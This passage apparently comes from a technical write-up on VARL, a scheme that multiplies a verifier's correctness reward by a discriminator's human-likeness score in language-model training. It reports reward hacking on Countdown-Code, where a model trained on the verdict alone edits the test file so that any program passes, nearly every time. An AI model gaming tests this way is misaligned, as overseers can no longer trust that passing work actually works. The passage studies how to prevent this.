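| Response | Verdict | D | Verdict + D | Verdict × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and human-looking | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct but odd | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong but human-looking | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong and odd | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Multiplying the correctness reward (1 or 0) by the discriminator's score D gives a wrong answer no reward, however human it looks. Adding them gives a wrong answer with D = 0.8 a reward of 0.8, and also requires choosing a weight for D, which the product does not need. If D counted double, that wrong answer would get 1.6, more than the 1.2 for a correct but odd-looking answer with D = 0.1.

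If wrong answers earn 0 and only correct ones earn the discriminator reward, that reward must never be negative, which rules out the log-odds. At D = 0.2 the log-odds are −1.39, so a correct answer would earn less than a wrong one. With D itself as the reward, the average reward is the share of correct answers times the average D among them. If the correct answers match the reference perfectly, D is 0.5 for all of them, so a correct answer still earns 0.5 more than a wrong one. Since wrong answers earn 0 regardless of D, the discriminator trains only on correct ones and can't tell the model's answers from the reference by their mistakes alone.

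Multiplying the verifier's reward by the discriminator's score D, instead of adding them, also helps when the verifier is flawed. In Countdown-Code, the model can edit the test file so that any program passes. Suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time and have a D of 0.8, while cheating always passes but has a D of 0.05. Cheating then earns more than the average honest attempt if the two are added (1.05 versus 1.00), but less if they are multiplied (0.05 versus 0.16).

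Damani and colleagues found a similar contrast in practice. Adding and multiplying the rewards worked about equally well for fixing bugs, where small edits both look human and often work. On Countdown-Code, multiplying did much better. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated in about 1% of responses. When trained on the verdict alone, the model cheated almost every time, and a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model didn't prevent this at any of the strengths tried. Such a penalty is calculated token by token, and a cheating response can consist mostly of ordinary tokens.

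About 10% of the demonstrations in this experiment also contained cheating. An ideal discriminator would therefore tolerate some cheating, so the method doesn't guarantee a low rate of it. If most demonstrations contained cheating, the discriminator would favour it.

On the other tasks, VARL preserved style with little loss in performance. It raised accuracy on bug fixes from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the verdict alone. Its edits stayed small, whereas the model trained on the verdict alone tended to rewrite the whole program. For stories, the verdict was whether another language model preferred the generated story to a human one. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%. The model trained on the verdict alone won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

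The product has a drawback when rewards are sparse, because the model learns nothing from a group of eight wrong responses. A sum would still give higher rewards to the wrong responses that look more human, and a step-level score could do the same for those with sounder reasoning. At 50% accuracy this hardly matters, because 99.6% of groups would contain a success if all questions were equally hard. At 2% accuracy, only 15% would. Multiplying therefore suits a model that already succeeds fairly often and needs to improve how it does so, while a model that almost never succeeds needs feedback that doesn't depend on the verdict.
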